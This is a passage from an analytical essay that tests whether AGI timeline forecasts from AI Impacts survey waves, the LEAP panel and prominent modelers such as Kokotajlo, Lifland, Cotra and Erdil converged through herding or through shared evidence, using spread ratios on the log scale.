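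An analyst could also look at which forecasts people revise towards the crowd. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a forecaster admits they are slow to update on less familiar questions, and move mostly "in the direction of the crowd" when such a question reaches the front page. This could be herding, or a sensible way to catch up with news that others have already read. Revisions in months without major AI news would be more informative, because a slow forecaster would have less to catch up on.

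If Metaculus has kept a record of who used the setting that hides the Community Prediction, their forecasts could also be compared with those of people who could see it. If the medians of people who could see the crowd's date converged while those of people who had hidden it stayed apart, shared evidence would be a less convincing explanation for the convergence, because both groups had access to the same news. But people who hide the crowd's date probably care more about forming their own views, and they can still read it in a news article. The two days in January 2020 when nobody could see the Community Prediction would give a cleaner baseline, but only for the weak question and the people who forecast on it in those two days.

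## What the AI Impacts surveys and other expert panels show

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, unlike Metaculus forecasters, answer without seeing the crowd's date, so any copying should narrow the spread of their dates less. The pooled date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the latest one. It is much harder to tell whether respondents' dates also moved closer together, because percentiles of individual answers are available for only one of the four surveys.

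### Four waves of researchers

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace explains in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that her team writes individually to every author it can reach from leading publication venues. The first two waves went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and paid respondents $50 each.

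Results from the December 2024 wave came out in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Because the answers date from December 2024, the surveys don't show how opinion changed in 2025 or 2026.

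| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Pooled 50% date, HLMI | Pooled 50% date, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | after 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) originally gave a forecast of 2059 for the 2022 survey, 37 years away. Grace and colleagues later changed it to 2060 after small improvements to the code and data cleaning. The change in the forecast between the 2016 and 2022 surveys was therefore no larger than this one-year correction.

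The questions hardly changed from wave to wave. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, using the same form of question throughout. Some give the years by which they expect the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. To keep the survey short, the team assigns many questions to random subsets of respondents, so in 2023 the HLMI forecast came from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast from 774.

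### How influence could still reach a respondent

Respondents can still know what other researchers think, since the invitations link to earlier surveys. According to Grace, the 2022 invitation linked to a Google Scholar page for the 2016 survey, and the 2023 links led to the 2016 paper's abstract and a page of 2022 results. Anyone who followed these links could have found a date to copy. But copying would have pulled the 2023 answers towards 2060, and the pooled date instead moved 13 years earlier, so few respondents can have simply repeated the old result.

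Influence through the wider field is harder to rule out. The 2023 wave ran in the autumn, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and after two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI. A researcher who saw respected colleagues sign those letters might have forecast an earlier date without learning anything new about the technology. Respondents also read the same papers and attend the same conferences.

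Grace and colleagues compared 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The pooled dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. A general change of mood in the field might be expected to move almost every date earlier, so respondents don't seem to have shifted their forecasts indiscriminately. However, some of the differences between tasks are probably noise, since only about 250 people answered about each one in 2023.

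The same survey asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". These answers could help test for herding, because people can't deliberately move towards a consensus unless they have some idea where it is. An analyst with the individual answers could check whether the people who said "not much" gave dates close to the median. If their dates were as scattered as everyone else's, respondents didn't know what their colleagues thought and could hardly have been copying it.

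### The dates moved earlier, but did people move closer together?

For 2023, Adamczewski gives the 15th and 85th percentiles of the raw answers, which span the middle 70% of respondents. The table covers respondents who answered with years.

| Milestone and chance | 15th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 85th percentile (years) | 85th divided by 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
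| HLMI, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 7.1 |
| HLMI, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 6.7 |
| FAOL, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 10 |

The middle 70% of respondents therefore put the 50% date for HLMI anywhere from about 2030 to 2073.

The equivalent percentiles for 2016, 2022 and 2024 can't be computed from the pooled dates alone. The most important figure for a herding test is how much the HLMI ratio of 7.1 changes between waves, and measuring that for any pair of waves requires the individual answers.

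Grace and colleagues plotted the pooled forecasts from the 2022 and 2023 surveys with a shaded band around each. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average view, and as they point out, it is thinner in 2023 because more people answered. Readers could mistake the thinner band for greater agreement, but going from 738 respondents to 2,778 would roughly halve its width even if they disagreed as much as before. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole plot.

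The pooled HLMI forecasts offer an indirect clue. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. In the 2023 forecast, those dates were 2027 and 2047, so the gap between them shrank from 31 years to 20. The gap hardly changed as a ratio, though. Measured from 2023, the wait until the 50% date was 6.2 times the wait until the 10% date in the older forecast and 6.0 times in the newer one.

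A large fall in disagreement would probably have changed that ratio. In 2023, stated uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the pooled variance on the log scale. If disagreement had fallen by a third since 2022 while each person's stated uncertainty stayed the same, the ratio would have been about 9 in 2022 and about 6 in 2023, assuming bell curves on the log scale. It was actually about 6 in both years. Respondents could still have converged a lot if they had also become less sure of their own dates, but that seems an odd response to a year of rapid progress. The calculation uses only the lower half of the pooled distribution, so it could miss convergence among people with late dates.

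The FAOL answers allow a rough test for excess narrowing over a longer period, because two waves have medians for all three probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 medians as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 for a 50% chance and 200 for a 90% chance. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100. The 90% answer was four times the 10% answer in 2016 and 2.5 times in 2023. This suggests that a typical respondent's stated standard deviation on the log scale fell from about 0.54 to 0.36, and the stated variance to 44% of its 2016 level. Under the shared-evidence rule, disagreement should also have fallen to 44% of its 2016 level.

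In 2023, the 85th percentile of the answers for full automation of labor (FAOL) was ten times the 15th. If the spread had shrunk to 44% of its 2016 size on the log scale, as the rule predicts, the 2016 ratio must have been almost 200, with the middle 70% of answers running from about 7 to 1,400 years. Measuring both waves from 2023 would make the required 2016 spread even larger. Researchers' opinions probably weren't that scattered in 2016. If they weren't, disagreement fell by less than the rule predicts, or even rose, and there is no excess narrowing to attribute to herding.

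This isn't strong evidence against herding, because the median 10% and 90% answers may come from different people, and herding could have narrowed the stated ranges. Grace and colleagues found that the pooled 10% date for FAOL was later in 2023 than in 2016, while the 50% date was earlier. The gap between the two dates could have narrowed entirely because people stated narrower ranges.

### Wording matters more than a year of news

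In 2023, the answers of respondents asked for probabilities implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years for those asked for years. The team assigned the question forms at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs about AI. The next table compares this gap with the changes between survey waves.

| Comparison | Waits (years) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 wave and 2024 wave | 24 and 18 | 1.3 |
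| HLMI, 2022 wave and 2023 wave | 37 and 24 | 1.5 |
| HLMI in 2023, giving probabilities and giving years | 34 and 17 | 2.0 |
| HLMI, 2016 wave and 2024 wave | 45 and 18 | 2.5 |
| FAOL and HLMI, both in 2023 | 93 and 24 | 3.9 |

The form of the question changed the forecast wait by more than it changed between any two consecutive surveys, but by less than it changed from 2016 to 2024. The choice between asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) made a larger difference than the whole change from 2016 to 2024.

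Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents give such different dates for the two milestones, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents consider four particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automatable. Thinking about difficult cases might make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when the machines would be feasible.

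Wording does not seem to explain the shift towards earlier dates, because even the longer of the two HLMI waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022.

Wording accounts for only part of the spread, since people who answered the same form of the question also disagreed widely. Among those who gave probabilities, the middle 70% of answers for HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. If both forms produce the same spread on the log scale, mixing them in equal numbers raises the standard deviation by only about 6%. Mixing HLMI and FAOL answers in equal numbers raises it by more, so leaving FAOL out of the next wave would lower it by about a fifth.

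Adamczewski nevertheless recommends combining the two questions when presenting results to the public, because readers otherwise remember only the HLMI date. He also raises the possibility that "expert opinion is undefined or unstable" on questions like these. A respondent who would say 20 years under one wording and 40 under another has no single private date to move away from when herding. Nobody answers both wordings in the same survey, so we can't tell from the data how common such respondents are.

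The gap between the milestones is another example of how years can mislead. The pooled FAOL date was 104 years after the HLMI date in 2022, 69 years after it in 2023 and 56 years after it in 2024. Researchers shortened both waits by similar proportions, so the wait for FAOL was still close to four times the wait for HLMI in all three surveys. The shrinking gap therefore doesn't show that researchers were beginning to treat the two milestones as the same event, and the puzzling difference between the two forecasts is proportionally about as large as before.

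### Different people each time

The published comparisons between waves don't follow individual respondents, so they can't show who changed their mind. The 2023 survey also drew respondents from four additional venues. Grace and colleagues report that this had no notable effect on opinion, which is reassuring for the average date, but a broader mix of researchers could increase the spread without changing the average.

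Who chooses to answer can also affect the results. In 2023, Grace found that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at about 84%. The latter group gave earlier dates for HLMI. If such differences stayed the same in every wave, they would have little effect on comparisons over time. But the response rate fell from 17% to 10% between 2022 and 2024, and those who stopped answering may have differed from those who continued.

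Portfolio reports that the 2024 wave probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its names. If these researchers tend to expect AGI soon, the survey is missing some of the earliest dates. If the dates followed a bell curve, losing the earliest 5% would lower the standard deviation by about 10%.

The surveys are large enough to detect a change of that size. If AI Impacts gave the HLMI question to the same share of people in 2022 as in 2023, about 230 people answered with years in 2022 and 860 did in 2023. Comparing those two groups could reveal a fall of about 10% in the standard deviation, so a modest change in who answered could produce a statistically convincing result.

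The cleanest comparison would use only NeurIPS and ICML authors who gave years for HLMI, since those are the two venues in every wave. It could also adjust the mix of countries and employers to match across waves. Adamczewski has published his code along with the 2023 answers, so the main remaining step is to do the same for the other waves.

### A panel that asks the same people again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids the problem of changing respondents. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI.

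The question defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that could outperform the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it could cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

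The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if it does agree, a median year of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave about 80%, with a median year of 2047. If panelists expect their colleagues to take time to accept superhuman performance, these dates are later than forecasts of the performance alone would be. But they are too early to compare directly with Metaculus because they exclude the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. Including it would move the median expert's date for an even chance of AGI to about 2057.

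The dates depend on panelists' expectations about each other. *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, drew criticism over a similar question, and according to a comment under the post, the institute changed its report in response. In the corrected version, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

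Such wording could make answers more similar without any herding. Suppose one panelist expects AGI in 2032 and another expects it in 2045. Both might say that a majority of the panel will accept that it has arrived by around 2047, because both are predicting when the same moderately sceptical colleagues will be persuaded. A narrow spread of answers to this question would therefore be weak evidence that panelists agreed about the technology.

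The institute's summary doesn't show how far apart the panelists were. Its quartiles for experts are worded as probabilities, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so they appear to describe a typical expert's stated uncertainty, not the range between early and late experts. For superforecasters the summary gives only the median. The two groups' medians are three years apart, so the groups roughly agree on average, but dates within each group could still be a century apart.

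The expert quartiles would still be useful for a later test. Measured from 2026, the wait until the 75% date is three times the wait until the 25% date, which implies a stated standard deviation of 0.81 on the log scale. If the panel answers the question again and that ratio falls to 2.4, shared evidence alone should reduce disagreement by about 36%. The institute could compare that predicted reduction with the actual change among matched forecasters.

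LEAP has so far repeated only one question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists answered it in the summer of 2025 and again in wave eight, using a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half, mostly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

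These figures show some convergence among matched forecasters, though not about AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its results, so panelists could have read the first set before answering again. They also had nine months of the same AI news. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. This could mean that people at the extremes were moving towards the middle, or that some people don't give very stable answers. The individual records would distinguish the two by showing whether the people who raised their forecasts had started low.

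Recent polls also have a problem that hardly existed in 2020, because some researchers now say AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

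A small poll known only from a news report is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, but it shows that future surveys will have to deal with people who answer "already". Like "never", that answer has no finite value on the log scale, though an analyst who uses percentiles can rank it before every future date. The 25th percentile in this poll is still a future date, but it would not have been if three more people had said "already".

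## What the forecasts of prominent modelers show

Prominent modelers publish forecasts under their own names, usually with reasons, so an analyst can follow the same person for years. They also read one another's drafts and sometimes work together, which gives them more chances to herd than survey respondents have. Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts moved much closer together between 2021 and 2025, but most of that narrowing disappears when the comparison includes one forecaster with much later dates.

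### Dated forecasts from the same people

Four modelers have given a median date at least twice. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential 2020 report that used the human brain to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the AI 2027 project, which Lifland co-authored. Ege Erdil worked at the research group Epoch AI and later co-founded the company Mechanize.

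| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median | Milestone | Other probabilities given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | about 2050 | Transformative AI | 10% by about 2032, 60% by about 2064 |
| Cotra | 2022 | about 2040 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 10% by about 2026, 60% by about 2050 |
| Cotra | Nov 2023 | about 2036 | 99% of remote jobs | |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2021 | 2029 | AGI | |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2023 | 2027 | 99% of remote jobs | |
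| Kokotajlo | Apr 2025 | 2028 | AGI | |
| Kokotajlo | Apr 2026 | mid-2029 | AGI | |
| Lifland | 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI | 10% by 2036, two thirds by 2100 |
| Lifland | Jul 2022 | 2050 | Transformative AI | 20% by 2036 |
| Lifland | Jan 2024 | 2038 | AGI | |
| Lifland | Apr 2025 | 2031 | AGI | |
| Lifland | Apr 2026 | mid-2033 | AGI | |
| Erdil | Nov 2023 | about 2063 | 99% of remote jobs | |
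| Erdil | about 2025 | 2055–2060 | US economic growth above 5% a year | |

Most of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in which their organisation, AI Futures Project, collected their past statements. It gives their January 2026 medians as December 2030 and January 2035, respectively. The organisation's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. The November 2023 answers come from *AI Timelines*, a written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues. Erdil's later date comes from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

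The milestones differ enough to affect the comparison. Transformative AI means AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution. Kokotajlo and Lifland now define AGI as AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work, but some of their older statements used other definitions. In November 2020, for instance, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return", which might come before AGI, would occur by 2030.

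Cotra's forecast moved ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022, partly because she changed her definition. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the automated researchers would quickly build the rest. She listed this first among her reasons for the shift. It moved her date closer to Kokotajlo's without either of them changing their mind about how fast AI would improve.

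Other modelers have given only part of what a matched comparison needs. Cotra later put her median at 2031 or 2032, but for a weaker milestone. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research raised his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), apparently also his, gives a median of early 2031 for the same milestone. Peter Wildeford and Tamay Besiroglu have also changed their dates, but only the direction of their changes is clear.

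### One forecaster decides the result

The next table compares the same people's forecasts at two dates and measures both sets of waits from the later date, so that the passage of time doesn't look like disagreement. Like the AI Futures Project, it treats a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year.

| Period | Forecasters | Latest minus earliest median (years) | Longest wait divided by shortest | Standard deviation of log waits |
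|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to start of 2024 | Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland | 31 → 11 | 6.6 → 4.1 | 0.83 → 0.64 |
| Start of 2024 to April 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland | 11 → 3 | 6.0 → 1.9 | 0.90 → 0.33 |
| Start of 2024 to April 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil | 36 → 29 | 18 → 10 | 1.18 → 0.98 |
| April 2025 to April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland | 3 → 4 | 2.3 → 2.3 | 0.42 → 0.41 |

Between the start of 2024 and April 2025, disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland fell by 63%. When Erdil is included, it fell by 17%. That may be an overestimate, because Erdil's later forecast is about economic growth, which he may not expect at the same time as the automation of remote work. If his date for remote work stayed at 2063, disagreement among the three fell by 11%.

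The early end of the range also depends on one person, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest median in every comparison. His waits are so short that rounding matters. In November 2023 he said four years, which means late 2027. Using late 2027 instead of mid-2027 would lower the starting ratio between him and Lifland from 6.0 to about 4.9.

An analyst could easily leave out Erdil's dates without noticing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the current discussion as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and attributes later dates to people who expect the current approach to AI to fail. An analyst who studied only the people inside that range would find closer agreement partly because later dates were excluded.

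The November 2023 debate shows most clearly how much forecasts differed, because three people answered the same question on the same day. They estimated how long it would be until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, so lack of thought doesn't explain the gap.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model in which AGI arrives once there is enough computing power to train it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think such a model had captured most of what mattered. He said that if he fully accepted it, he would more or less agree with Cotra. Without it, he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

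A forecaster in that position can change their median a lot by revising their confidence in the computing model. Suppose the wait for AGI has a median of 13 years if the model is right and 120 years if it is wrong, and the distribution in each case is a bell curve on the log scale with a standard deviation of 1. Even odds on the two cases give a median of about 40 years. Raising the chance that the model is right to 75% lowers the median to about 19. New evidence could justify that change, but excessive deference to Cotra and Kokotajlo could also produce it, and the published median would be the same.

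### Why Kokotajlo and Lifland converged

Kokotajlo's median AGI date was almost exactly the same in April 2026 as in August 2021, though in between it had moved two years earlier and then back. Lifland's median moved 27 years earlier over the same period, so his change accounts for nearly all of the long-run convergence. He may have given in to a persuasive colleague, or the evidence may have gradually favoured a view that Kokotajlo had reached first.

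Their disagreement fell most while they were working together. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said that in early 2024 he wrote the first draft of what became AI 2027, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and the three discussed nearly every part of the scenario.

Lifland has also explained each change, as far as he remembers. He moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because of "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He moved it to 2032 in December, after early versions of the team's forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI systems did better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. In April 2025 he moved it to 2031 because of further results from the model.

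On the log scale, the mid-2024 step accounts for about 23% of the convergence between the start of 2024 and April 2025, and Lifland's two later steps account for about 44%. Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 accounts for the remaining third. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, though he suspected that a recent slowdown in one kind of AI training had made him more receptive to it.

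Influence went both ways, and much of it consisted of arguments and calculations. Lifland's mid-2024 change to his forecast is the best candidate for herding, but he isn't sure why he made it, and his colleagues presumably gave him reasons as well as dates.

Lifland and Kokotajlo still disagree, even though they share a model. Lifland wrote for the AI Futures Project that the biggest difference in their dates for automated coding, apart from the numbers they put into the model, is probably "pure vibes-level". Kokotajlo looks at recent progress and feels full automation of coding is a year or two away, while Lifland feels it will take longer. That they keep publishing this difference suggests they aren't simply copying each other.

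### Close medians and very wide ranges

In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165. These ranges span 168 and 137 years. The two forecasters' AGI medians are only four years apart, although AGI is a less demanding milestone than superintelligence. One reader cited the ranges as proof that forecasters disagree a great deal, but another pointed out that each range describes one person's uncertainty, not the disagreement between people.

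Such wide ranges matter for the shared-evidence test because, if forecasters are responding to shared evidence, their medians should converge only as they become surer. In July 2022, Lifland gave transformative AI a 20% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the log scale. His 2026 range for superintelligence implies about 1.6. The milestones differ, but these figures do not suggest that he had become surer in proportional terms.

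His disagreement with Kokotajlo fell by about 59% on the log scale between July 2022 and April 2026, with both sets of waits measured from the later date. If their stated uncertainty stayed the same, the whole fall would count as influence under the test, with λ at about 0.6. This looks like a clear case of excess narrowing.

There are two good reasons not to call this convergence herding. Kokotajlo and Lifland shared their private analysis, which the test can't distinguish from copying. Also, a range from a couple of years to well over a century is what one would expect from people weighing two scenarios, one in which current methods work and one in which they don't. Their medians can converge after only a modest change in the odds.

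Cotra's forecasts raise a similar problem. She wrote in 2022 that her probabilities had become concentrated in a narrower band of years, and the time between her 10% and 60% dates had fallen from 32 years to 24. Measured from 2022, though, the wait until her 60% date went from about four times the wait until her 10% date to seven times. When a reader questioned the 10% chance by 2026, she agreed that it seemed a bit high and was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028. Even if she had moved it to 2028, the ratio would have risen slightly, to 4.7. On the scale that the herding test uses, she had become less sure, so shared evidence shouldn't have brought her forecast much closer to anyone else's.

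### Fifteen entries, but fewer independent views

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a wider group. It has 15 entries and places their forecasts at four dates: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. It includes only forecasters who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty.

- Between 2023 and early 2025, most forecasters moved to earlier dates. Besiroglu was an exception.
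- During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford, the Metaculus crowd and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, moved to later dates. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved to an earlier one.
- Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

The tracker applies one broad definition to every forecast, the automation of most purely cognitive work at better quality, speed and cost than humans, and its author admits that some entries fit it only loosely. A forecast of a "superhuman coder" may not mean the same thing as one about 99% of remote jobs. The author also rounded the dates on which people made their forecasts, and often had to guess when converting their stated ranges into comparable 80% intervals. The tracker is therefore useful for seeing who changed their forecast and in which direction, but not for calculating the spread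 precisely.

The list also contains fewer than 15 independent opinions. One entry is the Metaculus crowd, whose past members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, and another is FutureSearch's own forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote AI 2027 together, and Jurkovic worked with Lifland on its forecasting methods. Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize together. Leaving out Metaculus and counting each of these two groups once, with Jurkovic in the first, reduces the list to ten.

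Even those ten have contact with one another. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. But reading each other's drafts evidently doesn't make all these people agree, since he gives about a 6% chance to a prediction by Anthropic, whose head is also in the tracker.

Forecasters can all move their dates earlier without getting closer to agreement. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, which left the gap between the medians at four years. But measured from April 2026, the time until Lifland's median rose from 1.9 to 2.3 times the time until Kokotajlo's, so their disagreement grew in relative terms.

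Shared evidence explains fairly well why the forecasts moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's April update relied heavily on work by METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human. After newer models continued a fast trend, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

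Cotra reacted to the same results in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She had expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed half the time on tasks of about 24 hours. Within weeks of her forecast, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already reach about 12 hours, compared with about five for its predecessor. Greenblatt had extrapolated the same kind of trend about half a year earlier in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). None of them needed to copy another person's date to move their own earlier, but they all depended on the same measurements, so an error in METR's tests could mislead all of them at once.

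People can also accept the same measurements and draw different conclusions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If Erdil thinks a high score means little, more high scores won't move him much towards Lifland's view. This helps explain why disagreement can remain large after several years of dramatic, public progress.

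### Who people say they follow

The October 2022 forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* argued that few people who quote AGI dates have worked them out for themselves. It suggested that people were treating each other's dates as independent opinions, when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. The post warned that this would make people too confident, and that groups who talk mostly among themselves would settle on similar dates without good reason.

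*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AGI dates. It asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky formed a middle group. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

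The survey's organisers then grouped sources whose views rested on similar assumptions. One cluster contained Cotra, her 2020 report, Karnofsky and Christiano, whom they associated with Open Philanthropy. Another contained Yudkowsky and his organisation, MIRI, and Kokotajlo had a cluster to himself. A reader who deferred to Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano might therefore think that three experts had agreed independently, when much of their agreement came from a shared way of thinking.

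This is good evidence that a channel for herding existed, but it doesn't show how much herding took place. Respondents weren't asked how much weight they gave to each source, so someone who adopted Cotra's date looks the same as someone who moved slightly towards it. Anyone could take part, and people with a view of their own may have been more likely to answer. Some may also have claimed more independence than they had, since having one's own view is prestigious in these circles. Some of the deference may have been justified, in which case it wasn't herding.

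People can also defer to experts without noticing. A commenter on the October 2022 post argued that when an expert gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may believe they are judging the reasons when they are trusting the expert. Another commenter described the opposite habit in the AI safety community, where people who hear a well-known sceptic doubt that AGI is near become more convinced that it is. That would be anti-herding relative to the wider field, though it could strengthen agreement within the community.

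The modelers openly use each other's opinions. In the 2023 debate, Cotra and colleagues discussed whose judgement they trusted, and Cotra counted Kokotajlo among the few people whose published views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* had started with a slightly shorter timeline than Cotra and had since moved about halfway from her 2023 view (13 years) to Kokotajlo's (4 years), or to about 7 years by the geometric mean. The commenter also noted that AI had progressed much faster than in Erdil's scenario, so the shift may have been a response to evidence.

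The size of the influence can occasionally be estimated. In a forecast later in 2026, Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's boost to software engineers' speed was growing. A calculation from surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the team's simple version of the forecast, the boost has to double about 4.2 times before AI can replace the engineers, so his choice added about six months to the wait and moved him towards his colleagues' later dates.

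The AI Futures Project team also gives a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies, some of whom expect AI research to be automated sooner than the team does. It argues that if nobody at those companies thought this could happen by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in favour. This reasoning is sound as long as the company researchers know something that outsiders don't. If they got their early dates from reading AI 2027, the team would be counting its own opinion twice.

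FutureSearch goes further and treats expected changes in other forecasters' dates as a reason to change its own now. That might be a sensible way to correct slow updating. But if many forecasters did it, a rumour that forecasts were about to change could make them change.

Some forecasters try to prevent herding. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one explained that they usually publish numbers close to the view they held before deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". After they take other opinions into account, their distribution is a bit wider and its median later. A forecaster who does this may look like an anti-herder by the usual definition, because the published date is further from other people's dates than the one they privately believe. The commenter still couldn't fully separate their own view from other people's, because they had formed it by talking to many people.

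### AI safety leaders agree more than AI researchers

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference about threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees by what year they thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would exist. They defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. Among the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, the median answer was 2033, and answers ranged from 2027 to 2045.

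The organisers put the middle half of these medians at 2031 to 2036, while a commenter reading from the chart put it at roughly 2032 to 2037. By either estimate, the wait from 2026 to the 75th percentile is about twice the wait to the 25th. For the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the same ratio would be about 3.6 for HLMI and 4.5 for FAOL if their answers follow a bell curve on the log scale. The safety leaders' definition resembles FAOL but leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs, which probably removes some of the disagreement.

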